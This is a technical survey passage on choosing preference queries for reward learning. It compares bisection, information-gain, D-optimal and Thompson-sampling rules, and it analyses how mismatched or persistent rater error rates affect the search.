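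Ren and colleagues also tested logistic errors, and ANOLE, greedy bisection and random questions all performed about equally well. Most pairs of movements were easy to tell apart, so the simulated rater hardly ever erred. ANOLE's advantage in these tests therefore depended on a rater who often gets obvious comparisons wrong. They say the method is meant for such mistakes, but its benefit with real raters would depend on how often those raters make them.

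The trial with human answers covered three of the tasks, with 200 comparisons on each. The participant saw the two movements as paths on a flat diagram, with an arrow for the assigned goal, and picked the path that fit the goal better. On average, 6.2% of the answers were wrong, and the robots did better than they did with the simulated rater. At that error rate, a set of ten answers would contain more than two mistakes only about 2% of the time.

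This is the closest thing to a human test of an error-tolerant halving rule on reward comparisons, but the participant was following an instruction, and the researchers could count errors only because they had set the goal. The 6.2% error rate is far below the 20% estimated earlier from ChatGPT users who judged the same pairs twice, which is unsurprising because comparing a path with an arrow is much easier. Ren and colleagues report human results only for ANOLE, so the trial doesn't show whether ANOLE's questions saved any human effort.

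### Searching for an ideal point

Canal and colleagues' 2019 method estimates a person's ideal point instead of a set of weights, and assumes that people prefer whichever item is nearer to their ideal. For example, on a spiciness scale from 0 to 10, a choice between dishes at 2 and 6 tests whether the ideal is below or above 4. An ideal point can describe someone who likes moderately spicy food, whereas a reward that is a weighted sum of spiciness and other features always rises or always falls as a dish gets hotter.

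When the items come from a fixed collection, few pairs offer the cut that Canal and colleagues prefer, which is even and runs across the posterior's widest direction. They therefore give each pair the score

k × (posterior spread across the cut) − λ × |chance of choosing A − ½|.

The noise constant k is larger for pairs that people answer more reliably, and λ sets how heavily the score penalizes an uneven split. The program asks about the pair with the highest score.

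Calculating the chance of choosing A for every pair is slow. A faster version penalizes the distance between the cut and the posterior mean. A cut through the mean doesn't always split the posterior evenly, but the split can't be very uneven for the smooth, single-peaked posteriors in this model. When the posterior is wide compared with the noise, the less likely answer still has a chance of at least about 37%, and the information gain is at least about 0.95 bits.

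The test used data from crowdworkers, who had answered 958,479 questions about which of two foods was more similar to a third, covering 10,000 foods. Canal and colleagues used these answers to build a map in which similar foods lie close together and to set the noise level. They then placed simulated users at random points on a four-dimensional version of the map and generated the users' answers from the logistic model. The crowdworkers were not asked which food they would rather eat, and people might judge similarity more or less consistently than they judge their own preferences.

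Over 80 comparisons, averaged across 50 simulated users, both rules located the ideal point about as accurately as choosing the most informative pair directly. They did substantially better than random pairs and also ranked sets of 15 foods more accurately. Canal and colleagues present these results as curves and don't state how many questions the rules saved. When the errors came from a bell-shaped noise model that the program wrongly treated as logistic, every method did worse, but their order stayed the same.

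More surprisingly, random pairs with a sound method of updating beat two older methods in this test that chose their pairs deliberately but updated less soundly. One of the older methods repeated each question, took a majority vote, and ruled out every point on the losing side. The program with random pairs kept a full posterior, so it could use each answer without treating it as final.

### Asking for more than one bit

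All of these methods ask for a yes or no, or a choice between two options, so each answer provides at most one bit. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested questions with more possible answers. Their program learns which words have positive connotations. It can ask a person to label one word, to pick the most positive or most negative word from a list and label it, or to rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end.

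In the model, each word's score is a weighted sum of its features plus random noise. The noise is distributed so that the chance of picking a word is proportional to e raised to a multiple of its weighted sum. For a list of two words, this is the logistic choice model. The model treats a ranking as a series of such choices, in which the person picks the top word, then the best of the rest, and so on.

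The evidence for this model comes from human ratings of words and landscape photographs, and from the ages of people in pictures of faces. All rise roughly in a straight line with the weighted sum. For the words and landscapes, the remaining scatter is close to the assumed noise distribution. But that scatter is the difference between each item's recorded score and the line. If the features don't capture why people like a photograph, the difference will be there every time the program asks about it, unlike noise that varies randomly from one answer to the next.

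Martín-Urcelay and colleagues simulated answers by drawing each word's score from a distribution with the average and spread of its human ratings. They also timed 83 people answering the picking questions and 63 answering the ranking questions. The table shows how many questions the program needed to classify 75% of clearly positive or negative words correctly when it chose which words to ask about. The last column is that number multiplied by the time per question.

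| Question | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Seconds per answer | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four words and label | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank and divide four words | 120 | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduces the number of questions by 85% but the time by only about 42%. Picking one word from four saves slightly more time, although it needs more than twice as many questions. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing bits per second instead of bits per question. By that measure, the best picking question has three words and the best ranking question has ten, the longest list they considered. They report that choosing questions this way cuts learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. If people's response times followed a different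 pattern, picking from two words could be best instead.

A second test was closer to a question of taste. It used the ratings that members of an online photography community gave to more than 20,000 landscape photographs. Ranking needed 84% fewer questions than labelling to reach 63% accuracy. But each simulated answer drew on many people's ratings, so the program learned the community's taste and treated disagreement between members as noise.

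Both simulations scored each word or photograph in the same way whether the list had two items or ten. They therefore couldn't detect people becoming careless with long lists, which was one of Pallone and colleagues' reasons for preferring pairs. In Canal's thesis, however, real participants who ranked objects by their similarity to a reference object answered more consistently when they ranked a larger group than when they compared only two. Canal suggests that the extra objects make it clearer which kind of similarity matters. A third answer to a prompt might help a rater in the same way when the first two are better in different respects, but Canal's participants were judging similarity, not preference.

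## How does it compare with the query rules used in reward learning today?

Most programs that learn reward functions score each available pair of options and show the rater the pair with the best score. The choice of score matters most when the rater follows the logistic choice model.

Many scores, including Approximate Posterior Matching's, depend on two numbers: the expected log-odds of choosing A, m = μ·d, and their standard deviation under the posterior, σ = √(dᵀΣd). The table applies six scores to three pairs, assuming a bell-shaped posterior. The first pair is a near-tie. For the second, the asker expects a fairly clear preference but can't tell which option the rater prefers. For the third, the asker is fairly sure that the rater prefers A.

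| Score | Formula | Near-tie (m = 0, σ = 0.2) | Open (m = 0, σ = 2) | Lopsided (m = 6, σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer | h(average of f(L)) | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Information gain | h(average of f(L)) − average of h(f(L)) | 0.007 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Fisher information | f(m)(1 − f(m))σ² | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Variance of the log-odds | σ² | 0.04 | 4 | 9 |
| Variance of the choice probability | variance of f(L) | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
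| Approximate Posterior Matching (lowest wins) | m² + (σ − 2.4)² | 4.8 | 0.2 | 36 |

Halving and information gain pick the same question if the error probability is constant across pairs. They pick different questions when the rater is less sure about some pairs than others, as with the near-tie and the open pair here.

The Fisher information score comes from D-optimal design, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible by picking the comparisons whose combined Fisher information matrix has the largest determinant. Adding one comparison to those already answered multiplies the determinant by 1 + f(m)(1 − f(m))σ², so the rule picks the pair with the highest value in the third row. *Reviving The Classics* explains that this minimizes the posterior's entropy if the posterior is bell-shaped. The implied gain, ½ log₂(1 + f(m)(1 − f(m))σ²), is correct for the near-tie, at 0.007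 bits. But for m = 0 and σ = 10 it is 2.35 bits, and a yes-or-no answer can provide at most 1 bit.

Liu and colleagues list posterior variance among the common scores. Used alone, it favors the lopsided pair, even though the asker can already predict the answer with 96% confidence. The variance of the choice probability avoids this mistake because f(L) barely changes with L once the rater is nearly certain.

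In dueling Thompson sampling, the asker draws two weight vectors at random from the posterior and shows the rater the best available answer according to each. The method is meant to find answers the rater likes, and it doesn't score pairs on how much they reveal. Its questions therefore soon concentrate on good answers and reveal little about weights that matter only for comparing bad ones.

### Questions that people can answer

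Volume removal, a popular rule in robotics, picks the pair that maximizes 1 − s² − (1 − s)², where s is the asker's predicted chance of hearing "A". This equals 2s(1 − s), so it ranks pairs in the same order as the entropy of the answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that showing the same option twice maximizes this value, even though the rater can only guess and the asker learns nothing. They argue that the rule works in practice only because the search for the best pair often gets stuck on a different one.

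Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second seems equally likely. Under the rule, the robot might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The question splits the range in half, but few people could tell the options apart. They recommend information gain instead, because it subtracts the person's uncertainty from the robot's and so favors questions the person can answer easily.

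Information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions and 500,000 candidate questions. It also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than random questions.

Fifteen people then answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each rule in random order and rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose. In all three tasks, participants found the information gain questions easier to answer (p < 0.005). They also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and this difference was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005).

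At the end of the two simulated tasks, participants compared the behaviors the robot learned from each set of questions. They significantly preferred the one learned from the information gain questions (p < 0.05). This is good evidence that an asker should take the rater's uncertainty into account. But the study didn't test random questions, so it doesn't show how many labels either rule saves.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The asker subtracts each question's cost from its information gain and stops when the result is negative for every available question. Using this rule requires deciding how much a bit of information is worth. If a human comparison costs about $1.40 and the error probability is 0.2, each bit costs at least $5, because no question can yield more than 0.278 bits.

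### Bits that don't affect behavior

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object that information gain is designed to identify every weight, although many different weights can lead to the same behavior. Some weights may affect only a few of the choices the program will face, and others may matter where the questions are asked but not where the program will be used.

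Suppose the asker in the example of the eight raters will choose between answers that are equally polite and original, so it only needs to know how to trade accuracy against brevity. With p = 0.2, a halving comparison about politeness gains the same 0.278 bits as one about brevity, but those bits don't help it choose an answer.

Ellis and colleagues replace entropy with a measure of agreement, g(θ, θ′), which says how similarly two reward functions behave. The designer can choose any measure that suits the task. The asker then picks the question after which two reward functions drawn at random from the posterior should agree most. The score is

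sum over answers of: average[P(answer | θ) × P(answer | θ′) × g(θ, θ′)] / average[P(answer | θ)].

All the averages use the posterior from before the question is asked, so the asker can reuse one set of samples to score every candidate. Information gain is the special case where g is the logarithm of the posterior density.

In the example, let g be 1 if two raters give brevity the same weight and 0 otherwise. Two raters drawn at random initially agree on this weight half the time. They would agree 68% of the time after the brevity question, 55% after the question about a majority of the weights, and still 50% after the politeness question. The new rule therefore picks the brevity question, while information gain rates all three equally.

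Ellis and colleagues tested the method on three problems, each with a different setting for questions and for use:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
- A simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and a different model of arm then used the result.
- A program learned what makes good writing from comments on a veterinary forum, and Ellis and colleagues tested it on a philosophy forum. It described each comment by 11 features, such as sentiment and readability.

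Their method beat information gain on all three, by up to 85%, when they used agreement measures suited to the second setting. All the answers were simulated, and about 95% matched the true reward function. The results also fit those of Pallone and colleagues, who found almost no difference between reducing entropy and reducing prediction errors directly. Their test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. The objection therefore seems most important when developers will use the reward function on material that differs from what the raters saw.

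Neither method has the guarantee that halving has when the error probability is constant. Bıyık and colleagues offered a guarantee for greedy information gain in 2019, but Ellis and colleagues, who include Bıyık, write that none is known.

### What changes with a language model

In the examples so far, the features were fixed and the asker updated the posterior after every answer. Neither is usually true for a reward model built on a language model.

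The features come from the model's last layer and change whenever developers retrain the layers below. A question chosen to test one direction in feature space may test a somewhat different one after training. Liu and colleagues warn that methods based on Fisher information rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks.

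Computing the exact posterior over millions of weights is also infeasible. One substitute is the Laplace approximation, a bell-shaped distribution centered on the best-fitting weights. Its covariance is the inverse of a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves there. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies it only to the last layer, which has about 512 weights. This reduces the computation but ignores uncertainty about the features.

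*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler measure of uncertainty. It averages the last layer's activity over an answer, compresses the result with a fixed random projection, and checks how well past comparisons cover each direction. Training then pushes the language model toward answers in poorly covered directions. This changes which answers are available to compare, while the other rules only choose among existing ones.

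Many raters also work at once, so the asker may have to send out hundreds of comparisons before any answers return. Ranking the pairs and taking the top few hundred would produce many near-copies of one question. For the eight raters with p = 0.2, asking three people about brevity yields 0.59 bits, while asking about brevity, politeness and originality yields 0.83 bits, the same as asking those three questions in turn. When there are several weights, delayed answers may therefore lose the asker little information if the questions in a batch test different things. With a single weight, the questions can't be varied this way, and Horstein's scheme can't place the next threshold until the previous answer arrives.

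D-optimal design discourages near-duplicate questions because it scores a batch by the determinant of its combined information. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine such batches with a form of Thompson sampling for programs that learn by acting in an environment. The program draws reward weights at random around its current estimate, learns a behavior that suits them and compares it with its previous behavior. It then selects informative pairs from a batch of recorded behaviors and postpones its updates so that raters can answer in parallel. Schlaginhaufen et al. report that this method performed comparably to their one-question-at-a-time version with significantly fewer questions.

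### Gains over random selection

Most tests on language models have used other models as raters. *Reviving The Classics* compared eight selection rules, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models supplied the labels. In each round, the program chose between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from a pool of about 20,000, then retrained its own reward model.

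D-optimal selection on last-layer features did best at both ranking 500 answers to a new prompt and picking a good one. It was also more stable than the other rules, which included entropy of the answer, largest predicted difference and a batch version of information gain. Its results improved with smaller batches, as one would expect if quicker feedback helps. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size.

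Cercola and colleagues tested a mixture of Thompson sampling and variance. Their program draws a reward function from the Laplace posterior and picks that function's best answer. It then looks for a rival answer that either scores well itself or makes the choice probability as uncertain as possible, with a parameter α setting the balance. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and another model acted as the rater. The program updated its reward model after every 200 labels.

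| Selection | Accuracy after 1,400 labels (three runs) | Accuracy after 3,500 labels (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| Variance only (α = 0) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| Strong rivals only (α = 1) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every setting of α beat random selection, but the gains are hard to judge. Random selection did slightly worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that chance differences between runs and test sets are at least a percentage point or two. The larger test was also a single run, so it can't show which value of α is best.

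Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, report a larger reduction in labels. For each prompt, they collect answers from 30 language models and estimate each answer's reward and uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks. A selection rule then picks two of the answers for a large language model to judge. With as little as one-sixth of the labels, their best rules matched or beat earlier ways of building datasets.

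Two current rules favor pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality, which is nearly the opposite of splitting the posterior in half. One draws two reward functions from the posterior, as in dueling Thompson sampling, but shows the best answer according to the first and the worst according to the second. The other picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly be better by the widest margin. Both outperformed standard dueling Thompson sampling and a rule that picks the pair with the most uncertainty about which answer the rater will choose.

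A rule that picks questions for information gain would usually avoid pairs with predictable answers, since an answer that can be predicted with 98% confidence yields at most 0.14 bits. But developers also train on the two texts. Melikidze and colleagues build on the hypothesis that the difference in quality between the texts matters more for training than their absolute quality. If so, a comparison can be useful even when its label is predictable, and any rule based only on information gain would be a limited guide to collecting data for language models.

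### When random selection does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active and random selection during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. At each step the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and an AI judge labelled the selected pairs.

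The active rule first chose the prompts for which the model's answers were most unpredictable. From those, it took the answer pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, which measures how much training had raised an answer's probability. Oh and colleagues then measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the ones it gave before DPO. Random selection had a higher average win rate than the active rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model.

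| Judge | Combinations | Random ahead | Active ahead | Average effect of active selection on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (a weak reward model) | 9 | 7 | 2 | −4.5 points |
| Skywork (a strong reward model) | 9 | 4 | 5 | +0.5 points |
| Beaver (trained for safety) | 3 | 0 | 3 | +7.5 points |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 | −7.6 points |

The result for each combination is an average of only three runs, and some runs went badly wrong. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs for harmlessness with Beaver as judge, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Its accuracy didn't fall with active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may protect fragile models from collapse. This benefit was much smaller for the stronger models.

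Win rates are also a poor measure of progress with some judges. In one run, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering, and Beaver still preferred its empty responses more than 70% of the time.

Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time would be worthwhile if it saved many human labels, which cost over a dollar each, but here it brought no consistent improvement. Oh and colleagues suggest that the models' own answers already provide varied and relevant comparisons, and that the models have little left to learn from the labels after pretraining.

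The experiment tested only one active rule, which selects for large differences rather than for halving comparisons or information gain. The successful rules of Melikidze and colleagues also select for large differences, but the tested rule picks from one model's answers instead of 30 models' and has no posterior for identifying where its estimates are uncertain. The null result is therefore strong evidence against this rule and weaker evidence against the others.

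Two other findings suggest caution about reusing selected data or relying on AI judges. *ActiveDPO* (2025) fine-tuned one language model in two ways and found that the set of comparisons that worked best for one version worked worst for the other. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a judge's biases can cancel out over typical comparisons but not over the ones an active rule selects, so a judge that looks accurate on random pairs may give misleading answers to the selected questions.

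### How much can better questions add?

Capacity gives a limit that the other rules don't. If the labels in the smaller experiment by Cercola and colleagues had been as noisy as a human rater with p = 0.2, 1,400 of them could have conveyed at most 389 bits, or about 0.8 bits for each of the 512 last-layer weights. No selection rule could have determined all the weights precisely from that many labels. Most of the reward model's accuracy would have to come from features it already had, or from the fact that only a few directions matter.

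The same limit helps explain why random selection is hard to beat. Suppose there are many weights, random pairs differ in random directions, and p is always 0.2. Before any answers, every comparison halves a symmetric bell-shaped prior. Once the answers explain 10% of the variance in reward differences, a random comparison still gains about 94% of the maximum on average. At 50%, it gains about 68%. With thousands of weights and a small budget, the answers may never explain enough of the variance for halving to save many labels. Real features are less evenly spread, so the advantage of choosing questions could appear sooner.

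When rater errors are logistic, choosing questions carefully helps more, because random pairs include many near-ties that a good rule would avoid. This fits *Reviving The Classics*, where D-optimal selection did better than choosing the question whose answer was least predictable.

Approximate Posterior Matching's geometric score takes little compute, but the D-optimal score for a single question takes about the same amount because it needs only the same m and σ. The D-optimal score also ranks the three pairs in the table in the same order as information gain, while Approximate Posterior Matching ranks the near-tie above the lopsided pair. None of the language-model comparisons described here included Approximate Posterior Matching, so its speed is not yet a reason to prefer it to D-optimal design for reward models.

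## What if the rater errs more often than assumed, or repeats the same error?

Every rule that updates a posterior relies on a model of how the rater errs, and the asker may not notice if that model is wrong. The asker may assume the wrong error probability, or treat repeated answers as independent evidence when the rater is making the same mistake each time.

### The wrong error probability

Let p be the true error probability and q the one the asker assumes. In Horstein's scheme, a correct answer then multiplies the density at the true w by 2(1 − q) and a wrong one multiplies it by 2q. But the rater is right with probability 1 − p, so the logarithm of the density grows on average by

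(1 − p) log₂(2(1 − q)) + p log₂(2q) = 1 − h(p) − D(p‖q)

bits per answer. The last term is the relative entropy,

D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The asker therefore gets the channel's capacity minus a penalty for the wrong assumption.

| True error probability | Asker assumes 0.1 | Assumes 0.2 | Assumes 0.3 | Assumes 0.4 |
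|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | −0.42 | −0.12 | −0.004 | 0.03 |

An asker who assumes an error rate of 0.3 when the true rate is 0.1 learns 0.36 bits per answer instead of 0.53, but the belief still sharpens around w. If the asker assumes 0.1 and the true rate is 0.3, the growth is −0.10 bits per answer, so belief in the true value shrinks. When the assumed rate q is 0.1, growth becomes negative once the true rate p exceeds about 0.27. The limit is about 0.34 for q = 0.2 and 0.40 for q = 0.3.

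Negative growth can keep the search stuck at a false value. Suppose w is 0.7, the median has settled near 0.4, and the asker assumes an error rate q of 0.1 when the true rate is 0.3. The rater says "higher" 70% of the time. Each "higher" multiplies the belief in values well above the median by 1.8, and each "lower" multiplies it by 0.2. Ten typical answers, seven of them "higher", multiply it by 1.8⁷ × 0.2³, or about 0.49. Belief in values well below 0.4 shrinks even faster. The asker can therefore become increasingly certain of 0.4 even though most of the answers are "higher". With the correct q of 0.3, the same ten answers would multiply the belief in higher values by about 2.3, and the median would start moving up again.

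The reported confidence is also too high. After two matching answers to a question about the median, an asker that assumes an error rate of q = 0.1 assigns 98.8% probability to the direction those answers indicate. If the true error rate is p = 0.3, the correct probability is 84%.

### What the mismatch theorem covers

Shayevitz and Feder derive a general formula for a posterior matching scheme that was designed for one channel but runs on another. Under certain conditions, it reaches any rate below

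I − (D_channel − D_output).

Here I is the information that the inputs actually sent convey over the true channel. D_channel is the average relative entropy between the true and assumed channels, and D_output is the relative entropy between the actual and predicted output distributions. For a binary symmetric channel with equally frequent inputs, I is 1 − h(p) and D_channel is D(p‖q). Half the outputs are 1 under both the true and assumed channels, so D_output is zero. The formula then gives the same result as the calculation above.

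However, the theorem as stated doesn't cover Horstein's scheme. It requires the input and output to have a bounded, continuous joint density, and yes-or-no symbols don't. It also has these conditions:

- The true channel is not too sensitive to small changes in the input, as judged by the assumed model.
- D_channel is finite. Plain bisection fails this test, because it assumes q = 0.
- Some distribution of inputs stays the same from one step to the next when the mismatched scheme runs on the true channel.
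- Whatever the past outputs, each new one on average brings the posterior's cumulative distribution closer to a single step.
- From any input, the next input can fall anywhere in some small range around it.

Shayevitz and Feder single out the condition about the cumulative distribution as hard to check, because a mismatched scheme's outputs are generally no longer independent. So for Horstein's scheme, the growth formula describes the density at w but isn't enough to prove that the search succeeds.

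Numeric ratings seem to tolerate unexpected noise better, but the result that suggests this may not carry over to preference questions. Shayevitz and Feder show that the scheme for Gaussian noise keeps its full design rate when the noise is stronger than expected, and even when it isn't Gaussian, provided the theorem's conditions hold. The scheme does this by automatically raising the transmitter's power in proportion to the noise. An asker can't enlarge the difference between two options in that way.

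### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to assume more noise than expected, as Burnashev and Zigangirov's algorithm does. If p is 0.2 and the asker assumes 0.25, growth falls only from 0.278 to 0.268 bits per answer, so gaining 7 bits takes 26 answers instead of 25. The number rises to 29 if the asker assumes 0.3, and to 33 if the asker assumes 0.1. At this error probability, guessing 0.1 too high adds fewer answers than guessing 0.1 too low, and it doesn't bring the asker close to the point where learning reverses.

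*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* proves that this caution works, including for reward functions with several weights. If q is greater than p, a slightly randomised halving rule picks the wrong one of N candidates with probability at most N(1 − λ)ⁿ after n answers, where

λ = ¼ × (1 − q(1 − p)/(1 − q) − p(1 − q)/q).

This value of λ applies when the candidates divide the space of questions with flat cuts and the asker can pose any question in that space. At p = 0.2, λ reaches its maximum of 0.05 when q = 1/3. Finding one of 128 candidates with at most a 5% risk of error then takes about 153 answers, nearly five times the earlier estimate of 32. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and real searches should usually finish much sooner. The bound is also a poor guide to the best q, because it gives λ = 0 when q equals p, even though the scheme works well there.

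Another remedy is to estimate the error probability p from how often repeated answers agree, as with the ChatGPT users. If errors are independent and p is 0.2, a hundred repeated questions would determine p to within about ±0.08. An immediate repeat still provides 0.18 bits, compared with 0.28 for a new halving comparison, so the hundred repeats lose about as much information as 35 new answers would provide, which is more than the whole search for a single weight needs. The estimate is worthwhile only if the asker has many weights to learn or can reuse it in later sessions.

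If the rater's accuracy varies with the threshold, the asker must estimate it separately for each question. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* does this by asking each question several times and using the majority's share of the answers as the estimate. That estimate is too high on average, because the majority is sometimes wrong. If the rater picks each answer with equal probability, the majority's share of ten answers averages 62%, and the asker will treat noise as weak evidence.

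The alternative of repeating a question until a statistical test gives a verdict is even more expensive near the threshold. The same paper simulated such a test, set so that at least 97.5% of verdicts would be right:

| Chance that one answer is right | Average number of repeats per verdict |
|---|---|
| 70% | 34 |
| 60% | 159 |
| 55% | 692 |
| 52% | 4,951 |

In simulations by Rodriguez and Ludkovski, pooling answers from neighboring thresholds narrowed the reported intervals for the target, and those intervals contained the true value much more often.

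The asker can also learn p and w together by keeping a posterior over pairs of values. Suppose p is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability, and the asker poses one question twice. The answers agree with probability 0.82 if p is 0.1 and 0.58 if it is 0.3. If they agree, the probability that p is 0.1 rises to 0.59, and if they disagree, it falls to 0.30. The asker doesn't need to repeat questions, because the consistency of answers to different questions also gives evidence about p.

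Glimsdal and Granmo (2018), in *Thompson Sampling Guided Stochastic Searching on the Line for Deceptive Environments*, tested this approach with simulated answers. Their program draws a possible target at random from the posterior and asks about a threshold next to it. It stops when 95% of the posterior probability lies within 0.01 of the target. When answers were right 85% of the time and the program started with no information about their accuracy, it needed 36.4 questions on average. A broad prior centered on the correct accuracy reduced this only to 35.7, and one centered on 15% accuracy raised it to 41.2.

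Not knowing the rater's accuracy made a larger difference in two other tests, where the answers were right 80% of the time and the program used a grid of about 100 positions. The program needed 31 questions when it knew the accuracy exactly and about 51 when it considered every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely.

A prior that broad would make Horstein's rule fail. If the asker considers an error rate of 80% as likely as one of 20%, an answer at the median gives no information about the direction of w, so the median stays at 0.5 and the asker repeats the same question forever. The asker can avoid this by ruling out error probabilities above one half, which is reasonable unless the software has swapped the labels.

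Even with that restriction, median questions were erratic in Glimsdal and Granmo's tests. They added up the distance between question and target over 1,000 questions. With 85% accuracy and a target of 0.85, median questions averaged a total of 8.5, with a standard deviation of 31.5, so some runs must have gone badly wrong. Burnashev and Zigangirov's grid version averaged 2.5, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The grid version is probably the better choice for an asker who has to learn p along the way.

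### When the rater repeats a mistake

A persistent error is a mistaken answer that the rater would give again if asked the same question. Someone who misreads a technical answer as wrong will probably misread it tomorrow too. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018) describes the result of a repeated comparison with such errors as "always wrong or always correct". The error probability may still be 0.2, meaning that the rater misjudges one pair in five, but repeating a question no longer helps.

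The majority votes described earlier don't help if the rater repeats the same error. All 13 votes on a bisection question are then the same answer, so the chance that all seven verdicts are right falls back to 21%.

With a limited number of pairs, Horstein's scheme ends up repeating the same few questions, because its medians get closer together as the posterior narrows. Suppose the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, with one pair for each. The true w is 0.35, and the asker has narrowed it down to either the interval from 0.3 to 0.4 or the one from 0.4 to 0.5, with equal probability. Only the pair at 0.4 can separate them, and the rater misjudges that pair. Each time the asker uses it, the rater says "higher", and the asker multiplies the odds for the wrong interval by 4.

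| Times asked | Asker's belief in the wrong interval | Belief the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% |

After five answers, the asker computes odds of 1,024 to 1, but the rater has provided only one piece of evidence, worth 4 to 1. Questions at other thresholds can't correct the mistake, because they don't distinguish the two intervals, but they do limit its size. If the rater judges the pair at 0.5 correctly, the final estimate won't go past 0.5 and will be off by only one interval.

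### What the asker can still find out

The asker can find the exact interval if the rater's errors are independent. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) gives an upper limit on the average number of comparisons that a version of Burnashev and Zigangirov's algorithm needs. For 128 positions, p = 0.2 and a 5% risk of error, the limit works out at 48. If the rater repeats the same error every time a pair is shown, and each threshold has only one pair, no number of comparisons is enough to find the interval this reliably.

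Only pairs with thresholds between two values of w can tell those values apart, and each such pair counts only once. At p = 0.2, the chance that most of the answers are wrong is 20% with one pair, 10% with three, 6% with five and 2% with nine. If the thresholds are 0.01 apart, the asker can distinguish 0.305 from 0.395 with 98% reliability because nine pairs lie between them, but 0.305 from 0.315 with only 80% because there is just one.

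Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, work out the general limits for sorting n items when repeating a comparison always gives the same answer. Each pair's answer is wrong with probability p, independently of other pairs. Their algorithm, RiffleSort, works when p is below 1/4. With high probability, every item ends up within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position. The total displacement is proportional to n, so the average displacement does not grow with the length of the list.

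It has also been proved that no algorithm can do better, apart from the constants. Somewhere in a long list, several neighboring comparisons will be wrong together, and the data will not reveal it. The guarantee requires an error probability below 1/11 for every pair if that probability varies between pairs and may be close to zero for some. Raters who are nearly guessing on close pairs would not meet that condition.

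Finding one value is easier than sorting a whole list. Geissmann and colleagues describe a search that places a new item in a nearly sorted list of m items, in a number of steps proportional to log m, for any error probability p below one half. In preference elicitation, the new item is w and the list is the available pairs in order of their thresholds. The asker calculates the thresholds from the features, so the list is already in the right order. With high probability, the search places w within a constant times log m positions of its correct place.

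Precision therefore depends on how many different pairs the asker has, and extra answers to the same pairs don't improve it. If m pairs have evenly spaced thresholds, an error of log m positions corresponds to an error of about (log m)/m in w, which becomes small as m grows. The asker can use several pairs with the same threshold but different prompts and texts, and count only the first answer to each pair. Horstein's update is then correct again, as long as errors on different pairs are independent.

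Asking about new pairs doesn't help if the rater makes the same mistake on all of them. A rater who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will misjudge every pair in which the less accurate answer sounds more confident. The theory excludes this case because it assumes errors on different pairs are independent. An asker can reduce the problem by varying the tone so that the more accurate answer is equally likely to sound more or less confident, which keeps the errors from all biasing the result in the same direction.

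### Warning signs

The answers in Horstein's scheme can be used to check its noise model. If the model is right, the answers to median questions look like independent coin flips, because each question is chosen to make both answers equally likely. If the asker assumes an error rate of 0.1 but the true rate is 0.3, the median moves too far after the first answer, and the second answer points the same way only 46% of the time. If the asker assumes 0.3 but the true rate is 0.1, the median moves too little, and the two answers match 61% of the time. Detecting the smaller of these deviations from 50% takes hundreds of answers, so the check works better on pooled records from many searches. A long run of answers that mostly point one way is easier to spot, and may mean that the search is stuck at a false value.

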